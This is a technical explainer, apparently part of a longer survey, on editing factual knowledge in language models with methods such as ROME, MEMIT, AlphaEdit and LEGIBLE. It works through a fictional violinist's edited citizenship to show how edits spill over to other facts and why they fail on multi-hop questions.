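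Meng and colleagues chose the token and layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the hidden state from a clean run at one token and layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks had a much larger effect at that token than attention, so ROME edits W in one middle layer.

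### The ROME edit

ROME first computes Liv's key, k∗, by running the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with her name and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token.

The editor uses gradient descent to search for the new value, v∗, a vector that makes the model complete "Liv Aronsen is a citizen of" with "Japan" when v∗ replaces the block's output at the end of her name. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions for "Liv Aronsen is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes her as a violinist.

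The last step is to change W so that k∗ retrieves v∗. Let Δ be the change to W, and let r = v∗ − Wk∗ be the difference between the value the editor wants and the one W currently gives. The edit must satisfy Δk∗ = r. Since W is assumed to be the best fit to the existing pairs, the extra error that Δ causes on them is the sum of ‖Δk‖² over all the stored keys. Minimising this sum under the constraint gives a matrix of the form

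Δ = a(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The constraint then determines the vector a, because Δk∗ = a(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗) has to equal r. The full edit is

W_new = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean) and measures which neurons tend to be active together. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to activity patterns that many keys share.

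The added matrix is an outer product, r ⊗ u, with u = C⁻¹k∗/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). Tensor product representations use the same operation to bind a filler to a role. Here the filler is r, the change in value, and the layer retrieves it by multiplying the matrix by a key, as in unbinding. The dot product of u and k∗ is exactly 1. Ideally the dot product of u and every other key would be 0, but this is generally impossible with more subjects than neurons, so ROME minimizes the sum of the squares of those products.

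The outer-product form comes from the editing method, so it isn't evidence that training stored the original fact that way. Any smallest weight change that corrects the output for one key has this form. It is distinctive enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to help identify which layer of a model someone has edited. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to linear maps in Mamba, a different type of language model, so the form doesn't depend on the transformer.

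### How much of the edit reaches other people

For any other key k, the output of the layer changes by

Δk = r × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

So everyone receives Liv's change multiplied by a factor that depends on how much their key overlaps with hers. The factor is 1 for Liv and can be zero or negative for others.

Suppose each key has only two numbers. Liv's key is (2, 1), her brother Nils's is (2, 0), and Kari Lund's, an unrelated Norwegian's, is (2, −1). The first number is large for everyone, so let C have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). As before, (4, 0) stands for Norway and (0, 4) for Japan. The original W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so it maps all three keys to Norway.

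The difference r is (−4, 4). C⁻¹k∗ is (0.5, 1), and its product with k∗ is 2, so u is (0.25, 0.5). The edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (1, 2):

| Person | Key | Fraction received | Value after the edit | Fraction if the editor ignored C | Value in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liv | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 4) | 1 | (0, 4) |
| Nils | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0.8 | (0.8, 3.2) |
| Kari | (2, −1) | 0 | (4, 0) | 0.6 | (1.6, 2.4) |

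Nils ends up halfway between Norway and Japan. Without the covariance, he and Kari would both have ended up closer to Japan, because the editor would have treated the pattern everyone shares as part of what identifies Liv.

The same fraction determines how much of the edit reaches Liv under another name. If her stage name, "Livaro", produces a key with a fraction of 0.3, it receives 30 percent of the change. An ideal edit would have a fraction of 1 for every name and description of Liv and 0 for everyone else. But nothing in the formula identifies which keys belong to the same person, so "Livaro" and "Liv Aronsen" receive similar changes only if the model has given them similar hidden states before the edited layer.

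### Writing thousands of facts

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to make thousands at once. MEMIT doesn't require the new facts to be exact, and instead minimises the total error on old and new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the differences still to write. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys times a constant that sets how much the old facts count. For a single fact, this becomes

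Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗)

which is ROME's formula with an extra 1 in the denominator. With the numbers above, and C in place of C₀, Liv would receive two thirds of the change and Nils one third. The edit is weaker, but Nils still receives half as much as Liv.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer, then measures the gap between that state and the current one. The edit to layer 3 aims to close a sixth of the gap. Because changing one layer affects all the layers above it, MEMIT measures the gap again before editing layer 4, which is meant to close a fifth of what remains. This continues up to layer 8, where the edit aims to close the rest. If every edit had exactly its intended effect, each layer would contribute an equal share, so no single matrix would need a large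 change.

In a test with 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions after MEMIT, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it gave the new answer to 21.0 percent of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 percent.

### Projecting the edit away from other facts

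ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance to other facts small on average. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to eliminate it for a chosen set of keys, K₀. They multiply the edit by a projection matrix P that removes every direction those keys use, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then gives the same output as before for every key in K₀, however large the edit is. The editor calculates P once and can reuse it for any number of edits.

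Suppose the editor protects Nils, whose key is (2, 0). The projection then sets the first number of every key to zero, so Liv's key becomes (0, 1). Leaving aside a term that keeps edits small, the new edit is (−4, 4) ⊗ (0, 1). Liv's value gets the whole change, and Nils's stays the same. But Kari's key is (2, −1), so her value changes by −1 times that amount, from (4, 0) to (8, −4), whereas ROME had left it unchanged. If the editor protected Kari as well, the two protected keys would span both dimensions, leaving no direction in which to write the new fact.

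Real models have many more dimensions, but the same trade-off applies. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, usually far more facts than the layer has neurons. Almost no direction is completely unused, so they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The sampled facts are therefore only approximately protected, and other facts are protected only if their keys resemble the sampled keys.

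After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the model's score on closely related subjects that should not have changed fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent. It fell further with MEMIT, to 51.6 percent, and with ROME, to 49.4 percent. Facts near the edit may do worse. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J on facts near each edit that it had answered correctly before and that should not have changed. The model got 71 percent of them wrong after editing with AlphaEdit, and 66 percent wrong with either ROME or MEMIT.

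The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original editing scores for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only 48 to 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. GPT-J recovered to 98 percent on the edited facts at 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the model had run out of free directions. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation.

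The method also failed on the newer models Phi-3 and Gemma-2. It probably failed on Gemma-2 because that model rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, while the formula assumes that the model adds the output unchanged.

### Other facts about the same person

No projection of this kind can separate Liv's citizenship from her birthplace, because when her name comes before the relation, questions about either one produce the same key and retrieve the same edited value. Her birthplace stays unchanged only if v∗ changes what later layers read as her citizenship and nothing else. As with overlapping role vectors, whether this happens depends on how those layers read v∗.

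Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Relation Also Knows* (2025) that other facts about an edited subject often don't survive. When they used ROME to make the footballer Marco Reus British, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became British. They tested edited models on other facts about the same subject, checking whether the right answer was still more likely than the new object. For Liv, the check would be whether "Bergen" is still a more likely birthplace than "Japan". With ROME, only 41 percent of such facts passed in GPT-2 XL, 49 percent in GPT-J and 54 percent in Llama-2. The test is lenient in one respect. It compares the right answer only with the new object, so it would miss a change from Bergen to Osaka.

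Their alternative, RETS, edits the last token of the relation instead, and in a later layer (the 36th of 48 in GPT-2 XL). By then the hidden state combines the subject and the relation, so Liv's citizenship and her birthplace have different keys. But everyone's citizenship now has a similar key, so Liu and colleagues added a constraint to protect other subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

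| Method | Reworded questions about the edit | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |

All three wrote the requested fact every time. Moving the edit mostly changed which facts it damaged. An edit at the end of the subject spreads to other facts about that subject, while an edit at the end of the relation spreads to other subjects with that relation. This pattern is expected if spillover follows the overlap between keys.

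### When edits distort a whole structure

A model's hidden states can also arrange entities in an overall structure, which an edit may damage. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using an artificial world with 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each order had eight relations, one for each position up to four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through this world recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the order, and its hidden states formed rings that matched the circles.

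Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts with ROME and compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after. With D for the table of distances, their measure of distortion is

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

They call severe distortion representation shattering. The result depended strongly on how far the new answer was from the old one around the circle:

| Distance between old and new answer | R in the edited order | R in an order with no edits |
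|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 2 places | 21.93 | 21.89 |
| 3 places | 26.22 | 26.52 |
| 4 places | 27.90 | 28.68 |

The distortion was just as large in an order unrelated to the edit. Editing one place reduced recall of unrelated facts by about 2 percentage points, while editing two reduced it by about 67.

The spillover formula partly explains this. Everyone else receives a fraction of r, so for the same overlap, a larger difference between the old and new values causes more damage. But the damage should then grow in proportion to r, and it is hard to see why r would be twelve times as large for two places as for one.

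These edits contradict other facts the model has learned, which could itself lower recall. If entity 5 now comes directly after entity 3, the relations that skip two or three places are wrong as well, and no change to one fact could make them all agree. But recall also fell by about 22 points on average when Nishi and colleagues corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, which made its knowledge more consistent. Among these corrections, R accounted for 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues regard this and the effect of distance as strong evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the loss.

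A test on larger models used the months of the year, which also form a ring in Llama 3's hidden states. MEMIT edits changed the answers to prompts like "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from September to August, July or June. Larger shifts distorted the ring more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. The results reported for Mamba are similar. Each size of shift involved 36 edits to closely related facts, so a single edit to a large model would probably do much less harm.

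### Predicting which facts an edit will change

If overlap between keys causes spillover, we should be able to predict which facts an edit might disturb. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called GradSim. For each fact, they calculated the gradient of the answer's probability, which shows how changing each weight would affect that probability. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts.

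The connection with keys is easy to see for one matrix and one token. If v = Wk, the gradient with respect to W is itself an outer product, gkᵀ, where g is the direction in which v would have to move to make the answer more likely. The similarity between two facts is then

GradSim = cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)

Editing one fact strongly disturbs another only if the two facts have similar keys and their answers benefit from similar changes. Wang and Sun's formula for entanglement between names depends on the same factors.

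GradSim correlated strongly (up to 0.85) with how well edits spread to facts that should change. It helps explain why, after an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. But for facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in their probability.

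Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, had more success with a simpler measure, the similarity between two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers that editors usually target. Across five editors and three models, the rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the unwanted change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. They counted changes in either direction, which may be why GradSim did better here than in the earlier test. They also chose fact pairs to cover a wide range of effects, so the correlations would probably be lower for randomly chosen pairs.

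The hidden-state measure supports the explanation based on keys, because the key is calculated from a hidden state at the same token. Similar spelling is much less informative, at least for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught false facts to four recent models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and then tested facts up to five links away that the models had previously answered correctly. When the names of two entities were nearly identical, 64 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with about 35 percent when the names had little in common. But fewer than 1 percent of the pairs had names that similar, and the overall correlation between similarity of spelling and errors was 0.05.

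A better predictor was how many other facts had the same answer. In all four models, facts that shared their answer with many others were more likely to become wrong, so a fact whose answer is Norway would be at greater risk than one whose answer is a small village. ROME's formula doesn't apply directly here because Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices on many examples. They also tested only facts that the models had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score.

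### Editing related facts together

Spillover might be easier to control if the editor planned the new values of related facts together. Huang and colleagues developed a method for this, starting from a limit on what one matrix can do. For any two keys,

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W_new‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖

where ‖W_new‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. In the example with two-number keys, Liv's key and Nils's are 1 apart. If she is to be Japanese and he is to stay Norwegian, their values must be about 5.7 apart. The original matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2, so a matrix that separates them completely must be nearly three times as strong. A stronger matrix is likely to move other keys further too.

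For each edit, the method collects facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. It then searches for all the new values at once, with two penalties. One discourages large changes to a fact whose key is close to a protected key. The other discourages very different values for facts with similar keys. If the search can't find values that produce the right answers, the method cancels the edit. Otherwise it writes the values using AlphaEdit's projection.

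In Llama 3, the method scored 72.4 and 63.8 percent on two tests of facts that should stay the same, compared with 58.7 and 49.7 percent for the best existing editor. The edit success rate fell from 99.2 to 96.2 percent. Part of the gain came from cancelling about 4 percent of the edits, but the scores were still 66.5 and 57.2 percent when the method made every edit. Removing the first penalty lowered the two scores by 16 and 19 points.

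Even so, more than a quarter of the protected facts failed on one test and more than a third on the other. The method also needs a list of the facts that should change and their new answers. For Liv, the list would have to include that her country's currency is now the yen. A good score on such facts would therefore not show that the model had derived them from one shared representation of her.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

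ROME's success looks like evidence that facts are stored in the layers it edits. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used causal tracing to find the layers with the greatest effect on each one, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target.

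The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. It was most useful in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where it explained an additional 3 percent of the variation. The study covers only short English prompts and two older models. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing did help identify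 the right token to edit, the last token of the subject.

Their suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. For example, a large enough vector for Japan in the residual stream can outweigh a vector for Norway from another layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Causal tracing also measures where activations carry information during a computation, and the weights that produced that information may be elsewhere.

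This result is compatible with a shared representation of Liv, because an edit in any of several layers could change the hidden state at the end of her name. It is equally compatible with separate associations that all start from that hidden state.

The result weakens the argument that the edited layer must have stored the original fact because changing that layer worked. ROME changes what one matrix produces for one key. Anything other layers have stored about Liv and Norway remains in their weights, and a question about the founder of the Havn Quartet may still retrieve it.

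## Why edited facts often fail to reach their consequences

An edit affects an answer only if the model uses the changed weights to produce it. After a ROME edit to Liv Aronsen's citizenship, the model uses those weights directly when it completes "Liv Aronsen is a citizen of". It may not use them when asked for the citizenship of the founder of the Havn Quartet, because it may identify the founder as Aronsen at a different token or in a layer after the edited one. The result of such a test therefore depends on where the model identifies the person as well as on how it stores facts.

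### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built their benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half of the benchmark's 4,000 edits use recent facts and half use invented ones. For the invented edits, they took the new object from another fact with the same relation, so a country's false capital would still be a city. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, generated from templates and hand-written rules. They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer to the direct question, and used a test question only if the model had known the underlying facts before the edit.

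A 2023 study tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. Their average accuracy was between 38 and 66 percent. A simpler method left the weights alone and put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". It worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. Results also depended on how well known the edited entity was. After edits with ROME, GPT-J correctly answered 53.8 percent of questions whose answers follow from the edit by a logical rule when the entities were random, but only 5.5 percent when they were popular.

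Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, the model avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant. Separate storage would produce the old answer, so these other failures need a different explanation. The edit may have disturbed the computation without giving it a usable new value.

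Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, ran the six types of test on 100 edits to well-known entities. These are AlphaEdit's scores, with examples about Liv:

| Test | Example | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | The citizenship of Livaro | 1.00 |
| Compositionality I | The currency of the country she is a citizen of | 0.48 |
| Compositionality II | The citizenship of the Havn Quartet's founder | 0.00 |
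| Logical generalization | Her siblings, after an edit to her mother | 0.21 |
| Preservation | Her earlier awards, after an edit that adds one | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | Her birthplace | 0.60 |

*ChainEdit* describes logical generalization as the most challenging of these categories. However, Park and colleagues, who introduced the editor SUIT, found that all three editors they compared did worse on Compositionality II than on logical generalization. MEMIT and SUIT both scored 0.00 on Compositionality II.

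The edit scored 1.00 for an alias and 0.00 for a description, which suggests that its success depends on how the model identifies the subject. AlphaEdit changes MLP weights in a few early layers (4 to 8 in Llama 3). If the model has already linked "Livaro" to Liv by then, the stage name produces a key similar to the one for her name and retrieves the new value. With "the founder of the Havn Quartet", the model may not identify her until after those layers, and later layers may still supply Norway.

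The perfect score on aliases is less impressive than it looks, because an alias can share part of the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince" in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. The comparison between editors is also unreliable because, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, each method's scores cover only the edits that pass the initial check. In that paper's tests, between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 passed.

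### MQuAKE and two opposite failures

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested chains of two to four facts. In one example, an edit changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The right answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

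Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chains and answered 40.5 percent of the questions about them. After editing, it recalled most of the new facts but could rarely use them:

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions answered | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

These scores are lenient, since each question came in three wordings and the model needed to get only one of them right.

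Later editing methods of the same kind did not clearly improve on this. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared several on Llama 3 8B in *CaKE*. ROME scored 17.6 percent on the chain questions, MEMIT 11.5 percent and AlphaEdit 10.1 percent, so AlphaEdit's protection of unrelated facts did not help its edits reach their consequences. Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation scored 27.6 percent, and CaKE, which also fine-tunes the model but on specially designed examples, scored 57.3 percent. On the 70-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning scored 53.2 percent and CaKE 65.4 percent.

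Averages like these combine two kinds of question. If the question is about the citizenship of the quartet's founder, the edited fact comes last in the chain, and the answer is "Japan", the word the editor trained the model to produce. If the question is about the currency of Liv's country, the model has to continue from Japan to a fact it learned before the edit, and the answer is "yen".

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated the two kinds of question and found that AlphaEdit and fine-tuning fail on opposite kinds. After editing with AlphaEdit, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly answered 46 to 53 percent of questions like the one about the currency, but only 2 to 12 percent of questions like the one about the founder. After fine-tuning, they answered 30 percent of the currency type and 81 to 89 percent of the founder type. About four fifths of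 the two-hop questions in Shi's main test of Qwen2.5-7B were of the founder type, so an overall score hides most of fine-tuning's weakness on the currency type.

Shi's results also make Park and colleagues' score of 0.00 more credible. That score, from 100 edits, is probably based on a small number of questions, because few Compositionality II questions pass the benchmark's filters (25 to 40 from 273 edits in Shi's tests). But Shi found nearly the same failure with different questions and three models.

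### Subjects that appear too late

Layer depth may explain why AlphaEdit failed on the founder question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, traced two-hop questions through the 28 layers of GPT-J. At the last token of the prompt, signs of the unstated middle entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and signs of the answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the middle entity from the hidden state around layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely. Changing what the MLP blocks added in layers 17 to 21 had a similar effect. The model therefore seems to look up the last fact in layers well above the ones that editors usually change.

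They then used PMET, an editor similar to MEMIT, to change one fact in each two-hop question. The model answered 64 percent of the questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain and 3 percent when it came second. In longer chains whose last fact had been edited, the model gave the old answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before the edit. The old fact was still available to the later layers.

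One remedy, IFMET, edits each fact twice. To change Spain's capital to Hartford, it first edits early layers with the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper layers with a two-hop prompt that doesn't name Spain, such as one about the capital of the country that contains Barcelona. On questions where the edited fact is the last reasoning step, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5 to 33.4 percent.

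IFMET's second edit seems to need both the two-hop prompt and the deeper layers. On a smaller test set, PMET scored 15.9 percent and IFMET 28.4 percent. Using the two-hop prompt on early layers gave 15.1 percent, and using the ordinary prompt on deeper layers gave 17.7 percent. IFMET also needs a second fact that leads to the edited subject. In these experiments that fact came from MQuAKE's own data, so some of the editing prompts may have resembled the test questions. Yao and colleagues reimplemented IFMET and measured 23.2 percent on Llama 3 8B, which was better than ROME but slightly worse than fine-tuning.

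He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried a more direct approach in January 2026. They used ROME to write the same fact into several layers of GPT-J, so that the model could find a copy wherever it needed one:

| Edited layers | Correct when the edited fact comes first | Correct when it comes second | Similar subjects left unchanged |
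|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single edits follow the pattern the depth explanation predicts. An edit in an early layer works better when the edited fact comes first, and an edit in a late layer works better when that fact comes second. The late edit is also weak on reworded direct questions, where the model gave the new answer only about 30 percent of the time. He and colleagues suggest that rewording changes the key more in later layers.

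Six copies raised accuracy on founder-type questions tenfold, but the model also gave the new object as the answer for most similar subjects, and its writing became repetitive. When the edited fact came second, accuracy on the unedited fact before it fell from 75 percent with one copy to 50 percent with six. He et al. found that the edited model tends to give the new answer whatever the question is. The new object is always the right answer to the founder-type questions, so some of the 39.8 percent may be correct by accident.

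Edits to very late layers can't help with the currency question either. Yao and colleagues examined WISE, an editor that changes later layers, after using it to teach a model that Japan's official language is Korean. The new answer became likely only at layer 29, which leaves the model very few layers to look up anything else from it.

IFMET and the multiple copies improve some answers by repeating the edited fact along the routes that questions are expected to take, but they don't give the model one fact that every question uses. Johnston and colleagues inferred a similar arrangement in small unedited models, which seemed to store each fact once for each step. ACE, a 2026 editor that Shi places in the same family, also uses multi-hop prompts to change parts of the network that ordinary editors leave unchanged.

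### Facts a model can state but not use

Fine-tuning can change every layer and does well on the founder question, so its failure on the currency question must have another cause. Shi calls this failure the two-hop curse, a term Mikita Balesni and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model learned the new fact during fine-tuning and the other one earlier, but it can't combine them without writing out its reasoning.

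Shi trained a separate low-rank adapter for each edit, on a sentence stating the new fact and six paraphrases. The edited models stated the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time, but correctly answered only 30 percent of 213 questions that required combining it with a second fact. The models had already known 86 to 91 percent of these second facts. On the same chains of facts, with the original fact in place of the new one, the unedited models answered 51 to 54 percent correctly.

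The errors suggest where the computation goes wrong. Sometimes the model answers with the new object itself. After an edit that made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model completed "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is" with "Latvia". Between 25 and 56 percent of the errors after fine-tuning or CaKE were of this kind. In other cases the model continues from the old object. After an edit that gave gelato a Portuguese origin, the fine-tuned model still named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

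Shi first tested when unedited models use the intermediate entity, or bridge entity. In the prompt "The currency of the country of citizenship of Liv Aronsen is", the bridge entity is Norway, and the hidden state at the end of her name should come to represent it. Shi replaced that hidden state at one layer with the hidden state for Norway from a neutral sentence, "This is about Norway", and checked whether the answer improved.

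In Qwen2.5-7B, replacements in layers 2 to 10 worked best, raising accuracy from 6 percent to as much as 20 percent, while replacements in late layers did little. Writing the entity's name in the question gave 34 percent. These baselines are lower than the 54 percent above partly because Shi used different chains here and didn't check that the model knew the second fact.

Shi separately tested how late the model needs access to the entity by blocking attention from all later tokens to the bridge position, starting at different layers. The model kept 86 percent of its correct answers when the block started at layer 22 and 99 percent when it started at layer 24. This sets the upper limit of what Shi calls the reading window, which runs from about layer 2 to layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

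After fine-tuning, the hidden state in this window should represent Japan. Shi measured its distance from the model's normal representation of the new entity as

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the hidden state at the end of the description and e is the hidden state for the new entity in the neutral sentence. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning, so training had moved the hidden state slightly further away. It was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 percent of the questions. This measure is noisy, since the figure was already 23 percent before the edit, when the model had no reason to represent the new entity at all.

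Patching the fine-tuned models gives stronger evidence. Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the unedited model's representation of the new entity and changed nothing else. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55 percent. Accuracy reached 35–45 percent in Llama-3-8B and 45–51 percent in Qwen3-8B. When the old entity or an unrelated one was patched in, accuracy was at most 20 percent. The later layers could therefore still look up the currency of Japan, but the hidden state they received did not represent Japan well enough.

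### Writing the entity instead of the word

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the word "Japan" at the end of a sentence about Liv's citizenship. Nothing in that objective requires the phrase "the country of citizenship of Liv Aronsen" to produce the same hidden state as the word "Japan" does in an ordinary sentence. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds this requirement to the training loss:

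L_read = ‖hₜ(d) − eₜ‖² / ‖eₜ‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Liv Aronsen", hₜ(d) is the edited model's layer-t hidden state at the last token of d, and eₜ is the unedited model's layer-t hidden state for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Layer t is where the reading window ends, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. Aligning the hidden states at layer 10 worked less well, because the representation drifted away again before the model had finished using it.

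If this were the only addition, the model might make everyone Japanese. Shi therefore includes a term for three other people, such as Liv's brother:

L_keep = average of ‖hₜ(d′) − hₜ⁰(d′)‖² / ‖hₜ⁰(d′)‖²

where d′ describes another person's country of citizenship and hₜ⁰ is the hidden state before the edit. The total loss is

L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep)

with L_LM as the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The training data contains no two-hop questions. The results on the 213 questions were:

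| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Models edited with LEGIBLE used the new facts more successfully than the unedited models used their own. The scoring accepts an answer anywhere in the output and counts a question as correct if the model answers either of its two wordings correctly. Under a stricter score, which also rejects any output that mentions the intermediate entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE's accuracy fell to between 45 and 53 percent, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the unedited models and 11 to 21 percent for fine-tuning. About a quarter of the test questions contained a description that LEGIBLE had trained on, but accuracy was almost the same on the others.

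The improvement could have come from adding any target at the right layer, so Shi kept the layer, the weighting and the protected people the same and changed only the target. The range covers the three models:

| Target for the hidden state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new entity, as the model represents it in a neutral sentence | 62–71% |
| The new entity, in a prompt where the model is about to copy its name | 49–67% |
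| The same description, with the new fact stated in the prompt | 25–32% |
| The input vector for the entity's name | 25–27% |
| The output vector that makes the model say the name | 22–23% |
| An unrelated entity | 15–23% |

The output vector is the most informative control. It points in the direction that most directly makes the model say "Japan", but using it as the target did worse than fine-tuning with no target. Copying worked because the hidden state in that prompt still contains the model's usual representation of the entity. Later layers must be able to use the target as an entity, and promoting the right word isn't enough.

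Shi also compared editors by the share of the reading window in which the hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. The correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.95 across 18 versions of the editing methods in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.89 in Qwen3-8B, with 14 versions each. Many of these versions are LEGIBLE with a different weighting or target, so they are not all independent tests. AlphaEdit is a more independent test because it was not designed to change this hidden state. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had a share of 68 percent and an accuracy of 53 percent, close to the 67 and 51 percent of a weak version of LEGIBLE.

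This also helps to explain why AlphaEdit and fine-tuning fail on opposite questions. AlphaEdit changes the early layers at Liv's name, so when a question contains her name, the later layers often receive a usable representation of Japan. Fine-tuning gets the model to say "Japan" by many routes, including ones that don't begin with her name, but often without first forming such a representation.

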